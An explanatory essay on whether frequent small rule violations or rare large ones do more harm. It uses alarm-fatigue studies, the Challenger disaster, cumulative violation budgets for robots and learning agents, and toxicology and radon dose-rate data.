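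Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. They classed an alarm as actionable if it was accurate and called for treatment or a consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on the general ward were not. The researchers then timed how long nurses outside the room took to check on potentially critical alarms, and sorted these by the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. The response times, in minutes, were:

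| Earlier nonactionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, responses were slower across the whole distribution when more alarms had come before. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest became much slower. If one of the alarms is real, a delay of an hour matters more than a few minutes added to the average.

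Bonafide and colleagues say this is consistent with alarm fatigue but don't claim to have proved it. The most heavily exposed groups contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the sample was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the patients were. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017) adjusted for more of these differences in a longer study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*. Fewer than 1 per cent of alarms were actionable and the mean response took over ten minutes, so the nurses had reason to become jaded. Yet the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours did not predict how quickly they responded. They did respond faster to patients whose earlier alarms had required treatment, which the 2015 team had suspected but couldn't test. So the evidence that false alarms slow nurses down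 is weaker than the table suggests, and a serious incident may make an observer more alert.

Staff who can tell which alarms matter can also save their attention for those. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed a high-severity alarm in 11 seconds and a low-severity one in 132. The researchers estimated that 60 extra alarms an hour would add about half a second to the high-severity time and 12 seconds to the low-severity time. In the 2015 study, by contrast, the message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". The studies aren't exactly comparable, because confirming an alarm isn't the same as visiting a patient, but the difference is what one would expect if people mainly neglect alarms they know are minor.

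A supervisor of the delivery robot could be in either position. Suppose that eighty trivial alerts make him ten minutes slower to respond when the robot blocks a fire exit, and that each minute of delay does 8 units of harm. The alerts then add 80 units of harm, or one unit each, even if the breaches behind them harmed nobody. Including the severity of the breach in each alert might avoid most of this harm.

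The hospital figures concern many alarms within two hours, so they don't support packing small violations into a short time. Eighty alerts in an afternoon could wear out a supervisor who would easily handle eighty in a year. Fewer incidents would help him, whether the robot merges its violations or commits fewer of them.

### Getting used to small faults

Observers can also come to accept a series of small faults even when they watch them closely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

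Engineers had first found erosion in such a ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. The design allowed for none, but they investigated, calculated that the ring had a margin of safety, and judged the damage acceptable. When later flights came back with more erosion, they compared it with what they had already accepted, and each safe return seemed to confirm the earlier judgement. In Vaughan's account, nobody had to break a rule or ignore a warning, because the standard for acceptable erosion loosened gradually.

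This differs from alarm fatigue, in which people still regard a late response as a failure. More careful monitoring might not have helped the shuttle engineers, who were already measuring the erosion flight by flight. They lacked a limit that stayed fixed even after successful flights.

Vaughan's reconstruction of a single disaster doesn't show how often organisations accept small faults without coming to harm, or that one large fault would have produced a better response. In April 1985 one of the main seals failed completely and the gas began to erode its backup. NASA formally restricted further launches, but then waived the restriction for each flight that followed, including the one that ended in the disaster.

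## Do cumulative budgets invite frequent small violations?

The nurses and the shuttle engineers dealt with small faults that their equipment produced. A cumulative budget can itself help produce small faults, because an agent may divide its allowance into as many pieces as it likes. Whether the agent does so depends on what it gains from violations.

### What the budget permits

Suppose the town allows the delivery robot a total of 10 minutes of excess noise over 100 nights. Any excess noise in a night wakes the residents, which does 1 unit of harm, and each noisy minute adds another unit, so a night with $x$ noisy minutes does $h(x) = 1 + x$ units of harm for $x > 0$. The robot does 11 units of harm if it uses all 10 minutes on one night, 20 if it spreads them over ten nights at one minute each, and 110 if it spreads them over all 100 nights at six seconds each.

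By Jensen's inequality, the last pattern is the worst possible one for a concave harm. The total can reach

$$T\,h(B/T)$$

but can't exceed it. With a fixed cost, $h(x) = F + ax$, this worst case equals $TF + aB$. The budget limits only the second term. Cutting the robot's allowance from 10 minutes to 1 lowers the worst case from 110 to 101, and cutting it to six seconds for the whole period lowers it to 100.1. A town that responded to complaints by tightening the budget could take away 99 per cent of the allowance and prevent only 9 per cent of the potential harm.

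The worst case also grows with the number of occasions on which the agent can act. With the budget still at 10, three concave harms compare as follows:

| Harm function | One burst | Spread over 100 steps | Spread over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - e^{-x}$ | 1.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 3.2 | 31.6 | 316 |
| $1 + x$ | 11 | 110 | 10,010 |

The first harm never exceeds 10, however many steps there are, while the other two grow without limit. If no violation does more than $K$ units of harm per unit of violation, so that $h(x) \le Kx$, then the total can't exceed $KB$. This holds for $1 - e^{-x}$ with $K = 1$, but no such $K$ exists for the other two harms, because $h(x)/x$ rises without limit as $x$ shrinks. A budget on total intensity therefore does not bound total harm when each incident does at least some fixed amount of harm.

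Two practical details can restore a bound. One is that neighbouring violations may merge into a single incident. If the hundred steps were consecutive minutes of one night, a robot that was slightly too loud throughout would wake the residents once and do 11 units of harm. It would do the most harm by alternating between noise and silence, which allows at most 50 separate incidents and 60 units of harm.

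The other is that the cost may have a smallest unit. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe-learning methods, with a budget of 25 per episode. Some costs are binary, such as a cost of one for each step on which a robot exceeds its speed limit. A budget of 25 then allows at most 25 violating steps, and so at most 25 incidents. Other costs are graded. In a task where a walking robot has to avoid patches of ground, the cost grows with how far a foot lands inside the patch, so grazing the edge adds little. If each graze adds 0.1, the same budget allows 250 of them.

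A graded cost is usually the more careful measurement when the harm is convex. But when most of the harm comes from touching the patch at all, it permits ten times as many harmful contacts as the binary cost does. The binary cost, however, gives an agent that is going to exceed the limit no reason to exceed it only slightly.

### What the agent gains

A budget that permits a hundred small violations also permits a burst, or no violation. An agent in a CMDP chooses between these according to its reward, and harm affects the choice only so far as the designer has written it into the cost or the reward. Let $g(x)$ be the extra reward that the agent gets from a violation of size $x$. For the robot's 10 minutes, three possible gains give these totals:

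| Pattern | Gain $\sqrt{x}$ | Gain $x$ | Gain $x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation of 10 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| Ten violations of 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A hundred violations of 0.1 | 31.6 | 10 | 1 |

The robot chooses a hundred small violations under the square-root gain and the burst under the squared gain. Under the linear gain, it is indifferent between the two.

Both kinds of curve are easy to find. A van that covers 10 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour takes 12 minutes. Driving 10 kilometres an hour faster saves 2 minutes, and adding another 10 kilometres an hour saves only 1.4 more. A driver with a limited budget for excess speed would therefore save the most time by going slightly too fast on every trip. A robot that has to make noise for ten minutes to get a piano up the stairs has the opposite kind of gain, because after two minutes the piano is only partway up.

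Combining the two kinds of gain with the two kinds of harm gives four cases. In the table below, concave harm is $1 + x$ and convex harm is $x^2$:

| Gain from violating | What the agent does | Total if harm is concave | Total if harm is convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing ($\sqrt{x}$) | A hundred violations of 0.1 | 110: **conflict** (the least is 11) | 1: the least possible |
| Increasing ($x^2$) | One violation of 10 | 11: the least possible | 100: **conflict** (the least is 1) |

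These totals assume that the agent uses its whole budget. The agent's most profitable way of using the budget is also the least harmful in the two cases without a conflict, and the most harmful in the other two. The conflict at the bottom right is the familiar worry that an agent will save up slack and use it in a burst. In the conflict at the top left, the agent spreads the budget over frequent small violations, which a designer who watches only for bursts will miss.

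Training methods that put a price on violation reproduce the same choice. Suppose the agent pays $\lambda$ for each unit of violation. It then increases each violation until the next bit of gain is worth exactly $\lambda$. For the square-root gain this means

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{x}} = \lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{4\lambda^2}.$$

A penalty of about 1.58 per minute leads the robot to make 0.1 minutes of excess noise every night, which uses up the budget of 10 minutes over 100 nights. If the town makes the penalty ten times as high, each violation shrinks to a hundredth of its size, or less than a tenth of a second. The robot still wakes everyone every night, so the total harm falls only from 110 to 100.1.

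The square root makes this result more extreme because its slope is infinite at zero, so a small enough violation yields a net gain however high the penalty per minute. Most real gains probably have a finite slope at zero. Suppose instead that the gain is $\log(1+x)$ on ordinary nights and three times as much on ten busy nights. The robot then gains most by making one minute of noise on each busy night and none on the others, because a little more noise on a busy night would add 1.5 per minute, while the first bit on an ordinary night would add only 1. The harm is 20, far below 110, even though returns still diminish. With the square-root gain and the same busy nights, the robot would make half a minute of noise on each busy night and about three seconds on each of the other ninety, so it would still disturb all hundred.

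Diminishing gains therefore lead to frequent violations only if, on most occasions, a first small violation gains at least as much as the same budget would gain elsewhere. Similarly, under a linear gain, the robot is indifferent between patterns only if every night offers the same reward per minute. If one night offers even slightly more, the robot spends its whole budget there. An agent's own overheads also favour fewer, larger violations. If every noisy night uses battery power equivalent to half a unit of reward, the robot's best pattern under the square-root gain becomes ten violations of one minute.

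A cumulative budget permits frequent small violations, and diminishing gains give the agent a reason to prefer them. An operator can tell from the harm curve which pattern of violations would be worst, but also needs the gain curve to tell whether the agent is likely to produce it.

### Less damage is not always a better outcome

The burst does the least damage of any way to use the whole budget, but it also produces the least gain if gains diminish. Suppose people value each unit of the robot's gain as much as they dislike $v$ units of harm. With the square-root gain and harm $1 + x$, dividing the 10 minutes equally between $n$ nights has a net value of

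$$v\sqrt{10n} - n - 10.$$

If $v$ is 4, one burst is worth 1.6, forty nights are worth 30 and a hundred nights are worth 16.5. The robot still disturbs too many people when it follows its own interest, but forcing it into a single burst would lose nearly all the benefit.

In this example, using the whole budget in one burst is never the best choice. When $v$ is below 2, every way of using the budget does more harm than good, so the best plan is not to violate. When $v$ is above 2, the best number of nights is $2.5v^2$, which is more than ten. Different gains and harms would give different answers. The calculation also offsets harm to the residents against benefit to the delivery company, which the residents may reasonably reject.

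### Caps and pacing can backfire

The obvious remedy for bursts is to cap the violation in each step as well as the total. The strictest cap that still lets the agent use its whole budget is $B/T$, which for the robot is 0.1 minutes (six seconds) a night. Under this cap, the robot can use all 10 minutes only by making six seconds of noise on each of the hundred nights, which is the most harmful pattern.

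The town's cap leaves the worst case unchanged, because the budget already permitted it, but it removes less harmful alternatives. This matters when the agent would have chosen one of them. A robot with increasing gains would have used its budget in one burst, for a gain of 100 and a harm to residents of 11. Under the cap, its best remaining plan is a hundred small violations, for a gain of 1 and a harm of 110. A looser cap of one minute would lead to ten violations and a harm of 20.

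A robot with diminishing gains was already making a hundred small violations, so the cap changes nothing for it. The cap may even help if each noisy night uses battery power worth more than 0.01 units of reward, because the capped robot with increasing gains then does best to stay quiet. With convex harm, the cap works as intended and cuts the robot's damage from 100 to 1. The same rule can thus divide the harm by a hundred or multiply it by ten, and we can't tell which will happen from the budget alone.

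Pacing is a more flexible version of the cap. The method that Tomashevskiy proposes recalculates the limit at every step from the budget that is left. With $R_t$ the remaining budget, the threshold is

$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T - t + \epsilon},$$

where $T - t$ is the number of steps remaining and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A further factor between 0 and 1 lowers the threshold in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the agent proposes an action whose cost exceeds the threshold, the system replaces it with a safer one.

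Without the traffic factor, the robot's threshold starts at 0.1 minutes. If the robot uses exactly what the rule allows each night, the threshold stays at 0.1 and the robot again commits a hundred small violations. If it keeps quiet, the threshold rises to 0.2 after 50 nights, 1 after 90, and 10 after 99, so the robot may use all 10 minutes on the last night. Pacing therefore delays a large burst without ruling it out, which a designer worried about convex harm might not expect. For concave harm, pacing is better than the fixed cap because a patient agent can still concentrate its violations, which does less harm.

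An agent would have to learn to be patient, though, and Tomashevskiy adds the filter to a driving policy that has already finished training. The policy proposes the same actions it would have without the filter, so it doesn't plan around the threshold. The filter blocks large violations and lets through small ones, which do the most harm per unit of violation when every incident adds a fixed amount of harm. The filter can still reduce total harm if the policy mostly proposes large violations and the replacement actions are harmless.

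Tomashevskiy tested the method on simulated merging, motorway driving, intersection crossing and racetrack following, each with four levels of change in the traffic. Averaged over all tasks and levels, adding the filter to the policy cut the collision rate by 92 per cent, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. This is good evidence for the filter where the harm is a collision. Driving a little too close does no damage without contact, so an effective filter has to stop the few approaches that would end in a collision.

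The results provide much less evidence about frequent small violations. Tomashevskiy reports collisions, a "proximity risk" for near-unsafe encounters, and the smallest distance to other vehicles or boundaries. Proximity risk fell steeply in every task, which suggests that the filter didn't just replace collisions with many near misses. But the measure doesn't distinguish fewer encounters from milder ones. The smallest distance shrank in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the filter intervenes selectively and doesn't force cars to keep wide gaps. But the smallest distance records only the closest approach, so it can't show how often the cars came close. Tomashevskiy doesn't report the size of the budget or the number, size and timing of violations, and the experiments include no comparison with a fixed cap.

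### How trained agents spend their budgets

None of the available experiments tests concave harm directly. Researchers add up costs or count how often agents exceed their budgets, but they don't apply a fixed cost per incident or a ceiling on the damage. Their experiments can still show whether agents use their budgets and whether they concentrate their violations.

A training method can lead agents to use nearly all of their violation budget. When Tomilin and colleagues varied the training settings of three common methods, the final level of violation stayed close to the limit of 25 in most configurations. One likely reason is that these methods steer violations toward the limit. The simplest of them raises the penalty for violations when the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent stays below, so an agent with unused allowance faces a smaller penalty for further violations.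 Other agents leave most of their allowance unused. In four walking and running tasks, the method that Tetteh and Fleming designed had a mean level of violation between 0 and 2.4, under the same limit of 25. They had fixed the penalty for each task in advance, at a level that gave the agents little reason to violate.

Tetteh and Fleming also measured how unevenly cost was spread across episodes. In a task where a small robot pushes a block past hazards, their method had a mean cost of 20 per episode and an average of 204 in the worst tenth of episodes. A tenth of 204 is 20.4, so practically all of the cost came from one episode in ten. A standard method in the same task had a mean of 8 and an average of 76 in the worst tenth, which again accounts for almost all of the cost. These agents concentrated their violations in a few episodes, the opposite of the prediction in the top left of the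 gain-and-harm table.

That is weak evidence about what agents prefer, because neither method had learned to do the task. Their average reward was about zero, so the bad episodes look more like a robot getting stuck than like an agent using the budget to gain reward. Tetteh and Fleming's plots of cumulative cost also show that the worst navigation episodes collected violations over much of their length, not in a single burst. An episode with a cost of 204 could contain a few long stays inside a hazard or as many as two hundred brief contacts. If each contact did a fixed amount of harm regardless of its length, the two would do very different amounts of harm despite having the same total cost.

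Language-model agents offer a cleaner test of whether training changes the pattern. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained two sizes of the open Qwen3.5 model to complete everyday digital tasks by writing code for simulated apps. They limited the agent's turns, generated text, or calls to the apps, and told it at every turn how much of the budget remained. These budgets limit resources rather than harm, but the agent faces the same problem of dividing a total.

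An agent trained only to complete its tasks used about the same amount whatever its budget. Agents that also lost reward for overspending generally took more turns and wrote more text when they had a larger budget, especially on hard tasks. The number of app calls they made depended mostly on how hard the task was and changed little with the budget. So even agents that know their budget don't necessarily use it up when they gain nothing by doing so.

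The agents also regrouped their actions to suit what the budget counted. A turn counts the same against a turn budget whether it contains one call or several, so it works like a fixed cost. With a budget of 10 turns, the larger model made about 1.9 calls per turn under three of the penalties, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. The agent trained only on task success made about one call per turn at every budget. The instructions had advised all the agents to combine calls, so the penalties strengthened a suggested habit rather than leading the agents to discover it. Even so, the result suggests that what a budget counts can affect whether an agent divides its actions into many small groups or a few large ones.

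Lamb and colleagues found comparatively small overruns under two of the penalties, even though each was the same size for a slight overrun as for a huge one. This goes against the simple theory, which suggests that such penalties would encourage agents to go far over once they had exceeded the budget. The overruns were probably small because these penalties also cancelled the reward for finishing the task, so an agent that had gone over had nothing to gain by continuing.

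In explaining their choice of objective, Lamb and colleagues remark that a limit on expected cost can hide frequent individual violations. Suppose an agent may use 10 units per task on average. If it uses 11 units on ninety tasks and none on the other ten, its mean is 9.9, within the limit, although it exceeded 10 units on 90% of tasks. An average can also hide rare, large violations, as in the example from Tetteh and Fleming. Lamb and colleagues also warn that if a designer pools tasks with different budgets, the agent can exceed the tight budgets and compensate by staying well under the generous ones. These points concern what an average permits, and Lamb and colleagues did not design their experiments to show agents exploiting it.

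### Rare large overruns or frequent small ones

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest thing to a measured comparison. It studies agents that learn a new task from their own recent experience, without further changes to the trained network. In the Ant task, a simulated four-legged robot tries to run fast without exceeding a speed limit that it has to discover. Each trial has ten episodes of 200 steps. Each episode has its own budget, between 0 and 15, and unused budget doesn't carry over to the next.

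Kwon and colleagues compared two methods. Safe AD trains a network to imitate a hand-written teacher that takes its remaining budget into account. A-Lag adds a price on the predicted cost of each action, and raises it after an episode that went over budget. The researchers measured the excess cost, which is the amount by which an episode exceeds its budget, averaged over all episodes and counted as zero when the episode stays within it. This average is the share of episodes that go over, multiplied by the average size of an overrun:

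| Ant task | Episodes over budget | Average overrun | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lag | 18.4% | about 12 | 2.23 |
| Safe AD | 35.6% | about 6 | 2.17 |

The two methods have nearly the same excess cost, but A-Lag's overruns are half as frequent and twice as large. Which is worse depends on how harm grows with the size $y$ of an overrun. If every overrun had the average size for its method, a hundred episodes would do this much harm:

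| Harm of one overrun | A-Lag | Safe AD | Worse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y$ (linear) | 223 | 217 | About equal |
| $10 + y$ (fixed cost) | 407 | 573 | Safe AD |
| $\sqrt{y}$ (concave) | 64 | 88 | Safe AD |
| $y^2$ (convex) | 2,700 | 1,320 | A-Lag |

The harm functions are hypothetical, and real overruns vary in size. A few very large overruns could raise a method's total harm well above the figure here if harm is convex, while any variation in size would lower the total under the square-root function. But the table shows why a regulator who saw only the excess cost would have no basis for choosing between the methods.

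In HalfCheetah, a similar task with a two-legged runner, the roles were reversed, and A-Lag had the more frequent but smaller overruns. It went over budget in 15.8 per cent of episodes, by about 13 each time, while Safe AD did so in 12.3 per cent, by about 20. A-Lag's excess cost was also lower, at 1.99 against 2.46. If each overrun does a fixed harm $F$ plus harm equal to its size, A-Lag does less harm unless $F$ is greater than about 13. Neither method therefore reliably produces frequent small overruns, even across two similar tasks.

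In Kwon and colleagues' tests on Ant, A-Lag's penalty on cost made overruns slightly rarer but much larger. With the penalty held at zero, the same trained network went over budget in 21.0 per cent of episodes, with an average excess cost of 1.56 per episode, or about 7 per overrun. Turning the penalty on would reduce harm only if each overrun had a fixed cost above roughly 26 units. The effect may not be stable, since most of the accompanying rise in average cost came from one of the three training runs.

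All these figures describe budget overruns, not how an agent spends its allowance while it stays within budget. Subtracting the excess cost from the mean cost gives the average amount spent within budget, which on Ant was about 1.9 units for A-Lag and 3.4 for Safe AD, out of an average allowance of about 7.5. So both methods left more than half their allowance unused on average, even though they exceeded it in many episodes. The averages don't show whether a robot that used three units broke the speed limit once for three steps or three separate times.

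The teacher also influenced how the agents spent their budgets. Once it had found the speed limit, it ran at the slowest speed known to use up budget for as long as the remaining budget allowed, and otherwise at the fastest speed known not to. If each incident adds a fixed amount of harm, one long, mild violation like this is among the less harmful ways to spend a budget. Agents that imitated a teacher programmed to exceed the limit on one step in every ten would presumably have learned a more harmful pattern with the same budget.

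## How can one tell which regime a harm is in?

On the Ant task, whether A-Lag or Safe AD is more harmful depends on which invented harm function one applies. An operator choosing between them would need measurements of real harm. The operator wouldn't need the whole harm curve, because a few comparisons can show whether merging violations would raise or lower total harm. But the order matters, because each comparison depends on earlier choices.

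### Choose the unit and define an incident

Suppose that noise 10 decibels over the limit does one unit of harm, 20 decibels two units and 30 decibels three. This harm is linear in decibels but steeply concave in sound energy, because every extra 10 decibels means ten times as much energy. The tests have to use the unit the budget is measured in, because the agent can divide up the total in that unit.

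The answer can also depend on how an incident is defined. Suppose residents lose 14 minutes of sleep when the robot makes noise for one minute, and 2 more for each further minute. An analyst who treats the whole episode as one incident will find a fixed cost. An analyst who treats every minute as an incident will find that the first does much more damage than each later one, which looks like habituation. Both describe the recorded nights correctly, but they may disagree about the effect of the robot falling silent for ten minutes and then starting again. Only an experiment with pauses can settle that, so the definition has to be provisional. The analyst might begin by assuming that five quiet minutes end an incident, and revise this later.

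### Split, average and space

The split test compares the harm from one violation of size $a + b$ with the combined harm from two separate violations of sizes $a$ and $b$. If

$$h(a+b) < h(a) + h(b),$$

merging the two lowers the total. If the inequality runs the other way, splitting does. The test needs no formula for $h$, which is an advantage when a convex and a concave formula can fit the same data almost equally well, as they did for deaths from particles. It does need violations that differ only in size. If the robot makes long noises only on summer evenings, when everyone is still up, long noises will look harmless. Assigning the sizes at random is the best protection.

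One split test covers only one pair of sizes. To cover a range, the analyst divides the harm at each size by that size and checks whether this average keeps falling as size increases. As long as it does, merging incidents within that range will not increase the total harm.

The spacing test keeps the size of the violations constant and varies the time between them. If a violation does less harm soon after another one, either the victims have habituated or the two are really one incident. If it does more harm, the victims have become sensitised.

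### An invented example

Suppose the town gives sleep trackers to volunteers in 25 similar streets. In each street the robot makes excess noise for 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, once each, in random order and a week apart. The average volunteer loses this much sleep:

| Length of noise | Minutes of sleep lost | Sleep lost per minute of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14 | 14 |
| 2 minutes | 16 | 8 |
| 4 minutes | 22 | 5.5 |
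| 8 minutes | 46 | 5.75 |

Merging two noises into one of twice the length reduces sleep loss when the merged noise lasts up to four minutes, but seems to stop helping beyond that. Two separate one-minute noises cause 28 minutes of sleep loss, compared with 16 for a single two-minute noise. Two separate two-minute noises cause 32 minutes, compared with 22 for a single four-minute noise. Two separate four-minute noises cause 44 minutes, compared with 46 for a single eight-minute noise.

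If each average has a standard error of 2 minutes, the differences have a standard error of about 4.5 minutes, because any error in the figure for the shorter noise counts twice. The first two mergers save 12 and 10 minutes, each more than double that standard error, but the 2-minute loss from the third could easily be due to chance.

The harm in these figures seems to combine a fixed loss per incident with a further loss that accelerates as the noise continues. Each extra minute of noise takes away 2 minutes of sleep at first, then 3, then 6. The average loss per minute falls only because even the shortest noise takes away 14. The formula $13.5 + 0.5x^2$ comes within half a minute of every figure and puts the least-harm incident size at 5.2 minutes. An analyst who looked only at the shortest and longest noises would miss this, because the elasticity of harm between them is 0.57, which would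 suggest that merging always helps.

For the spacing test, the robot makes two noises of two minutes each, with gaps of different lengths:

| Gap between the noises | Sleep lost to the second noise | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 | 21 |
| 2 hours | 23 | 39 |
| 1 day | 19 | 35 |
| 1 week | 16 | 32 |

When the second noise comes ten minutes after the first, most residents are still awake, and the pair causes about as much lost sleep as one four-minute noise. The town should therefore count the two as a single incident, and its provisional gap of five minutes was too short. When the gap is two hours, the second noise takes away 7 more minutes of sleep than an isolated noise, perhaps because people find it harder to get back to sleep a second time. The excess of 3 minutes after a one-day gap is within the margin of error. An experiment with only one gap would have found either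 habituation or sensitisation, but not both.

### The same dose at different speeds

Toxicologists have long compared equal totals delivered in different ways. An old principle, Haber's rule, holds that the harm from a poisonous gas depends on the concentration $C$ multiplied by the exposure time $t$, so that one minute at 10 parts per million is as bad as ten minutes at 1. Ten Berge and colleagues (1986), in *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases*, re-analysed raw data from published experiments that had varied both. They found that $C \times t$ was not always a good guide to how many died, and that

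$$C^n t,$$

with an exponent $n$ different from 1, was often a very good one. Toxicologists call this quantity the toxic load.

The toxic load equals $D\,C^{\,n-1}$, where $D = Ct$ is the total dose. For a fixed dose, a higher concentration raises the load when $n$ is above 1, so spreading the dose over a longer time reduces the harm. It lowers the load when $n$ is below 1, so a short, intense exposure does less harm than a long, weak one. When $n = 1$, which is Haber's rule, only the total dose matters.

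Most measured exponents are above 1, so spreading a fixed dose over a longer time lowers the toxic load. About 90 per cent of the exponents for the 20 chemicals in the 1986 analysis lay between 1 and 3. *Estimating Health Effects of Accidental Releases of Toxic Chemicals* gives a range of about 2 to 3 for ammonia and chlorine, although some later work suggests a lower value for chlorine. The exponent was 1.36 for rats that breathed hydrogen cyanide for between 10 and 30 minutes. Delivering a fixed dose ten times as fast multiplies the toxic load by 2.3 if $n$ is 1.36, by 10 if it is 2, and by 100 if it is 3. Deaths need not rise in the same proportion, because ten times a very small load may still cause no deaths.

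These experiments usually hold the concentration constant until the exposure ends, so they don't test how spacing affects the harm. Suppose someone breathes a gas with $n = 2$ at 10 parts per million for one minute, breathes clean air for eight minutes, and then breathes the gas at the same concentration for another minute. Adding up $C^2$ over time gives a load of 200, however long the pause. Another method uses the average concentration over the ten minutes, 2 parts per million, and gives a load of only 40. Researchers had proposed several such methods but had no experiments with varying concentrations to choose between them, so an American defence agency paid for a series on rats in 2012 and 2013.

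### Radon in uranium mines

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of rock. Its decay products collect in the lungs and give off alpha particles, which can cause cancer. Researchers measure the airborne concentration of the decay products in working levels (WL) and total exposure in working level months (WLM). Breathing air at 1 WL for 170 hours gives an exposure of 1 WLM.

Lubin, Boice and colleagues (1995), in *Radon-Exposed Underground Miners and Inverse Dose-Rate (Protraction Enhancement) Effects*, pooled 11 groups of miners, among whom 2,701 had died of lung cancer. They described a miner's risk, relative to that of someone without exposure, as

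$$1 + \beta \times \text{WLM} \times \text{WL}^{\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma$ is negative, a given total does less harm when the miner receives it at a higher concentration, which is called the inverse exposure-rate effect. The estimate of $\gamma$ was negative in every group except the French miners, and close to −0.79 in each of the three largest. Since WLM is concentration multiplied by time, the extra risk is proportional to $C^{1+\gamma}t$, which corresponds to a toxic load exponent of about 0.2. With $\gamma$ at −0.79, receiving the same total at a fifth of the concentration, over five times as long, leads to about 3.6 times the extra risk.

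The effect depends on the total exposure. When Lubin and colleagues sorted the miners by total and applied a similar power of the concentration to the whole relative risk within each band, they found these exponents:

| Total exposure (WLM) | Lung cancer deaths | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 358 | −0.13 |
| 50–99 | 213 | −0.46 |
| 100–199 | 461 | −0.41 |
| 200–399 | 508 | −0.59 |
| 400–799 | 613 | −1.07 |
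| 800 or more | 432 | −1.21 |

Below 50 WLM the exponent is not clearly different from zero. Lubin and colleagues offer an explanation based on cells being more sensitive to radiation at certain stages of their division cycle. A short, intense exposure reaches only the cells that are then at a sensitive stage, and may hit each of them more times than needed to damage it, while a long exposure also reaches others as they enter that stage. At low totals, alpha particles rarely cross the same cell twice, so the rate can make no difference.

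The newest pooled analysis of all periods of uranium mining, *Radon and lung cancer in the pooled uranium miners analysis (PUMA)* (Kelly-Reif, Bertke and colleagues, 2023), confirms the main pattern in a much larger sample. It combined seven groups from Europe and North America, with 119,709 miners and 7,754 lung cancer deaths. Each unit of exposure did 60 per cent as much damage between 0.5 and 1 working levels (WL) as it did below 0.5 WL, 42 per cent as much between 1 and 5 WL, and 17 per cent as much above 5 WL.

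Studies disagree about where the effect starts. *Lung cancer risk among German male uranium miners* (Grosche and colleagues, 2006) found a strong effect at high totals but no significant one below 100 WLM. Below that total, Kelly-Reif and colleagues still found that a unit received at 1 to 5 WL did about half as much damage as one received below 0.5 WL. Their estimate for rates above 5 WL was close to zero, but it rested on 138 deaths, and the true value could be as high as 37 per cent.

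With ordinary X-rays, splitting a dose usually reduces the damage. X-rays leave sparser damage in a cell than alpha particles do, and the cell can repair much of it within hours. Radiobiologists often describe the killing of cells by a dose $D$ (strictly, minus the logarithm of the fraction that survive) as

$$\alpha D + \beta D^2.$$

Dividing the dose into $k$ equal parts, with enough time for repair in between, leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the second to $\beta D^2/k$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, one dose of 10 units gives 13, and ten doses of 1 unit give a total of 4. Radiotherapists divide treatment into many sessions partly to spare healthy tissue. Two kinds of radiation can belong to opposite regimes, so knowing that a hazard is radiation isn't enough to tell which regime it is in.

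### How a curve can level off falsely

A harm can appear to level off because of who the researchers studied or how they measured exposure. *Attenuation of exposure–response curves in occupational cohort studies at high exposure levels* (Stayner and colleagues, 2003) lists several explanations for levelling off in studies of workers, including true saturation. Another is that relative risk has a ceiling. If 40 per cent of people get a disease without any exposure, exposure can make it at most two and a half times as common. Calculating the number of extra cases as well as the relative risk shows how near the ceiling is.

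Harm among workers can falsely appear to level off at large exposures, because people who fall ill tend to leave the job and those who stay long enough to accumulate a large exposure are fitter than average. One can check for this by comparing people who have worked for the same length of time. Kreuzer and colleagues (2023), in *Updated risk models for lung cancer due to radon exposure*, did this for 58,972 employees of the Wismut company, which mined uranium in East Germany. With this comparison, their estimate of the extra risk from 100 WLM, received recently and at low concentrations by a miner under 55, rose from 1.62 to 2.50 times the normal risk.

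In the pooled data, the same adjustment strengthened the inverse exposure-rate effect. *Updated cancer mortality among uranium miners on the Colorado Plateau* (Schubauer-Berigan, Bertke and colleagues, 2025) reports that before the adjustment, a unit of exposure above 5 WL did 31 per cent as much damage as one at lower rates, and afterwards it did 25 per cent as much. Presumably miners who built up their exposure slowly had to be healthy enough to stay for years, which had hidden part of the harm from slow exposure. So this bias does not explain the radon effect, although it could easily create a similar one elsewhere.

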